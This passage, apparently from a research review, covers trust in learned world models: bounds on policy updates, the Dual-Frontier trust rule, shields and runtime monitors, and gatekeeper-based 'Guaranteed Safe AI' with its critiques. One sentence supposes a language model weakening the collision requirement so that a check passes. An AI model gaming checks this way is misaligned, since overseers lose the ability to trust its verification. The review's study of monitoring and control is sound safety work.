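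The second problem is that merging states can be harmless under one policy but harmful once the policy changes. Suppose a robot always takes the corridor and earns a reward of 6 in both the morning and the afternoon. A model that merges the two periods into one state still predicts this reward correctly. But if the robot then discovers that the shortcut earns more in the morning, it may start using the shortcut in the merged state, and therefore also in the afternoon, when the shortcut is worse.

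One remedy is to change the policy in small steps. In every state, the new probability of each action, divided by the old one, must lie between 2 − C and C, where C is slightly more than 1. For a neural world model, C must also be below 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor. This limit is about 1.01 at γ = 0.99. With that limit, a robot that takes a shortcut 1% of the time needs at least 390 updates to reach 50%. It uses the shortcut more and more during those updates, so a serious risk will probably appear in the data before the robot comes to rely on that route.

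They prove that the true gain from an update is at least the gain predicted by the model minus

ζ = N (L_R/γ + K L_P) (1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)).

Here N is the average episode length, L_R and L_P are the average one-step errors on the old policy's data, K limits how sharply values can differ between similar states, and D is the largest factor by which the update raises any action's probability.

This guarantee is weak in practice, like the bisimulation bounds for small abstract models. Suppose γ = 0.9, D = 1.05, L_P = 0.001, episodes last four steps and reward predictions are perfect. With discrete states and rewards scaled to between −1 and 1, K is 20, so ζ is about 2.3. With rewards on that scale, replacing the corridor with a perfectly safe shortcut gains only about 0.04. Smaller updates don't solve the problem, because they can gain only a little, while the last factor in ζ is still 20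 even when the policy doesn't change. The model therefore has to be extremely accurate before the theorem guarantees any gain.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, modifies PPO, which already discourages large policy changes, by subtracting the model's prediction errors from each action's estimated advantage. Actions with poorly predicted results therefore score lower. This discourages the policy from leaving the permitted range but doesn't strictly prevent it.

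In a small maze built around the merging problem, PPO merged two states that needed different actions and scored about 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them apart and scored about 8. DeepSPI also scored better overall than PPO on 57 Atari games with added randomness, and it had lower transition errors than a similar method without the limit on updates. In these tests, however, the policy learned from real experience, and the world model only helped shape its representation of the game. A policy that Delgrange and colleagues trained on the model's rollouts made progress in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the other methods.

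### Comparing the predicted gain with the possible error

A model can support a particular decision without being accurate everywhere. In *Dual-Frontier* (September 2026), Zhu, Chen and colleagues ask when an agent can trust its world model for one specific change in behavior.

Zhu and colleagues first show why an agent can't simply learn from its failures. A bad result may come from a wrong model or from a planner that makes poor use of a good one. They separate the two by asking how well the same planner would have done with a perfect model. They then prove that it isn't always possible to work this out from records of the agent's ordinary behavior, however many there are, because the answer may depend on actions the agent never tried. For example, a robot that always takes the corridor has no records of what would have happened if it had taken the shortcut.

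Their rule is to accept a change only if

S − B − ξ > 0,

where S is the estimated gain in the model, B is an upper limit on the model's error for this comparison, and ξ allows for errors in estimating S. If S exceeds ξ but the full condition fails, the change is promising but unproven, and the agent gathers evidence about it. In the warehouse after ten clear trips, S is 2, B is 60 × 0.259 = 15.5, and ξ is 0 because the calculation is exact. The result is −13.5, so the robot should test the shortcut further before relying on it. After 100 clear trips, B is 1.8 and the rule accepts the change.

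One way to calculate B is to take the worst case over all transition probabilities consistent with the data, but this requires many samples. For example, in a problem with 16 states, four actions, four-step episodes and rewards from 0 to 1, even 10,000 samples of each action in each state leave an error of at least 0.38 by this formula, in a return that can't exceed 4. The required data grow with the inverse square of the margin, so a gain half as large needs four times as many samples. A method that needs less data is to measure the model's errors on earlier decisions and assume that new ones are similar, but that assumption can fail when the environment changes.

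Zhu and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds with 16 states and four actions. Among 400 pairs of cases with identical records, ordinary data identified the cause of failure 50.25% of the time, no better than guessing. Targeted tests raised this to 100%. Across 11,520 proposed decisions, the rule cut harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%.

They also applied it to language models that call software tools. A second language model served as the world model, proposing changes to each call and predicting their consequences. The table shows average success on three benchmarks under different rules for accepting those changes.

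| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never accept | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always accept | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Pessimistic | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| Consistency | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Dual-Frontier | 91.6% | 92.0% |

On the benchmark that was hardest of the three for this world model, every rule except Dual-Frontier made the agents perform worse than they did alone, and Dual-Frontier improved them by only 9 and 3 points. The allowance for error explains only part of the result, since with Llama, a version that used only the predicted gain averaged 84.6%. These tests show that selective trust can work well, but they don't demonstrate a worst-case guarantee, because the rule relied on calibration from similar requests.

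### Blocking actions and stopping on a surprise

A shield is a program that sits between the policy and the environment. It uses a model to calculate the risk of the proposed action in the current state, then either allows the action or substitutes a safer one. If the maximum allowed risk of collision is 5%, a shield that uses p = 0 lets the robot enter the shortcut, while one that uses the upper bound of 26% stops it from entering.

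A shield therefore needs a good estimate of the risk, even if the rest of the model is poor. Delgrange objects that current methods for building safety into training require an accurate model of the safety-relevant dynamics, assume full knowledge of the dynamics, or don't scale to large problems. A shield also has to act early enough. It can stop the robot at the entrance, but once a forklift is right in front of it, there may be no safe action left.

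A runtime monitor compares each prediction with what happens and stops the agent when they differ, as Rodionov's game-playing agent did when a plan went off course. In a random environment, a single mismatch is weak evidence that the model is wrong. If the model predicts a 1% risk of collision per trip, one collision is compatible with that prediction, but two or more in 20 trips would occur only 1.7% of the time if that prediction were correct.

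Comparing a model's predictions with what happens may not reveal an error until the accident itself. Wang and colleagues describe a robot whose model loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path. By the time the robot detects the obstacle, it may be too late to brake. A readable model can help because engineers can monitor variables that change before an accident, such as a forklift's position.

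Stopping is useful only if the agent has something safe to switch to. One design pairs an advanced controller with a simpler backup. Before each step, the software checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If not, the backup takes over immediately. The software then needs reliable predictions only a couple of steps ahead, but someone still has to establish which states the backup can recover from.

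### Checking the model while the agent learns

An error estimate can become outdated as the policy or the environment changes, so Delgrange proposes updating it throughout learning. If forklift traffic increased and the safety margin shrank, the verifier could reject a risky policy update, direct the robot to collect data in the affected area, or refine the model. The current error estimate would also determine how far ahead the robot could plan.

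He proposes that, in unfamiliar situations, a language model write a new specification and a new world model as a program. A model checker would look for violations, the language model would fix them, and the agent would try out the result and collect more data. His paper is a research agenda without experiments, and only some parts of the proposed system exist.

| Part | Demonstrated | Only proposed |
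|---|---|---|
| Error estimates | Average error of a small abstract model, measured on a policy's own data | Local estimates that stay valid as the policy changes |
| Policy updates | Theorems for small updates, and an algorithm based on them | A practical algorithm that also uses the world model to choose actions safely |
| Verification | Model checking of a finished model | A verifier that guides exploration and learning |
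| New situations | Language models that write world models as code | A language model and a verifier that revise the model and specification together |

Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow, and that errors may grow as the specification drifts. A language model allowed to revise the specification could also make the shortcut pass the check by weakening the requirement to avoid collisions, so a person would need to review such changes.

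### Guarantees for advanced AI

Some researchers want to use the same components to contain much more capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. In one version, a "gatekeeper" checks each proposed action and allows it only if it comes with a valid proof.

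They argue that AI systems need guarantees because tests can cover only some of the situations a system will encounter. The model can be incomplete, but it should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than can really occur. The interval from 0 to 26% is a small example of this. If the specification limits the collision risk to 5%, the verifier rejects the shortcut even though p is unknown.

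The main objection is that a proof about a model may not hold in the real world. The most serious dangers involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail. One critic argued that a machine for synthesizing DNA can't be proven safe, because predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one tool among several but says many papers substantially overclaim.

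Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being precise. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. For the virus, she suggests checking only whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, and she concedes that the full defense she builds on it is beyond current technology. Martinez Suñe adds that the aim is a quantified limit on risk, not a failure rate of zero.

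These replies answer the demand for a perfect model, but they leave the harder problem of showing that the cautious model includes everything that could happen. If all ten trips took place in the morning, the upper limit of 26% may be false in the afternoon, and no proof based on it would reveal this. A limit wide enough to be certainly true may also be too wide to permit anything useful. In the discussion below Ammann's reply, one critic called the claim that such useful limits are feasible "risible" and dismissed the whole program as "vaporware".

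This guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a runtime monitor can check whether the model still seems to be right. The same critic said that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee, but that applies only to an unconditional one.

The proposal is more convincing when engineers can narrow the problem. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, wrote in the same discussion that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, so the DNA machine wouldn't have to judge which ones are dangerous. The proof would show only that the machine can't make anything not on the list. This requires a model of the machine rather than of human biology, though safety would still depend on the board's judgment and the machine's physical security. Ammann considers the approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

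The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a program run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In November 2025, ARIA said it had dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research because the program's leaders expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the necessary capabilities soon (ARIA, 2025).

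By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, as she wrote in *Safeguarded AI*. As the program's new director, she reported that it had moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that help AI systems write and check formal models and proofs. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where the system to be verified is often software, so there is less of the physical world to model. The program runs until the end of 2027, and its plans for power grids, supply chains and clinical trials have not yet produced results.
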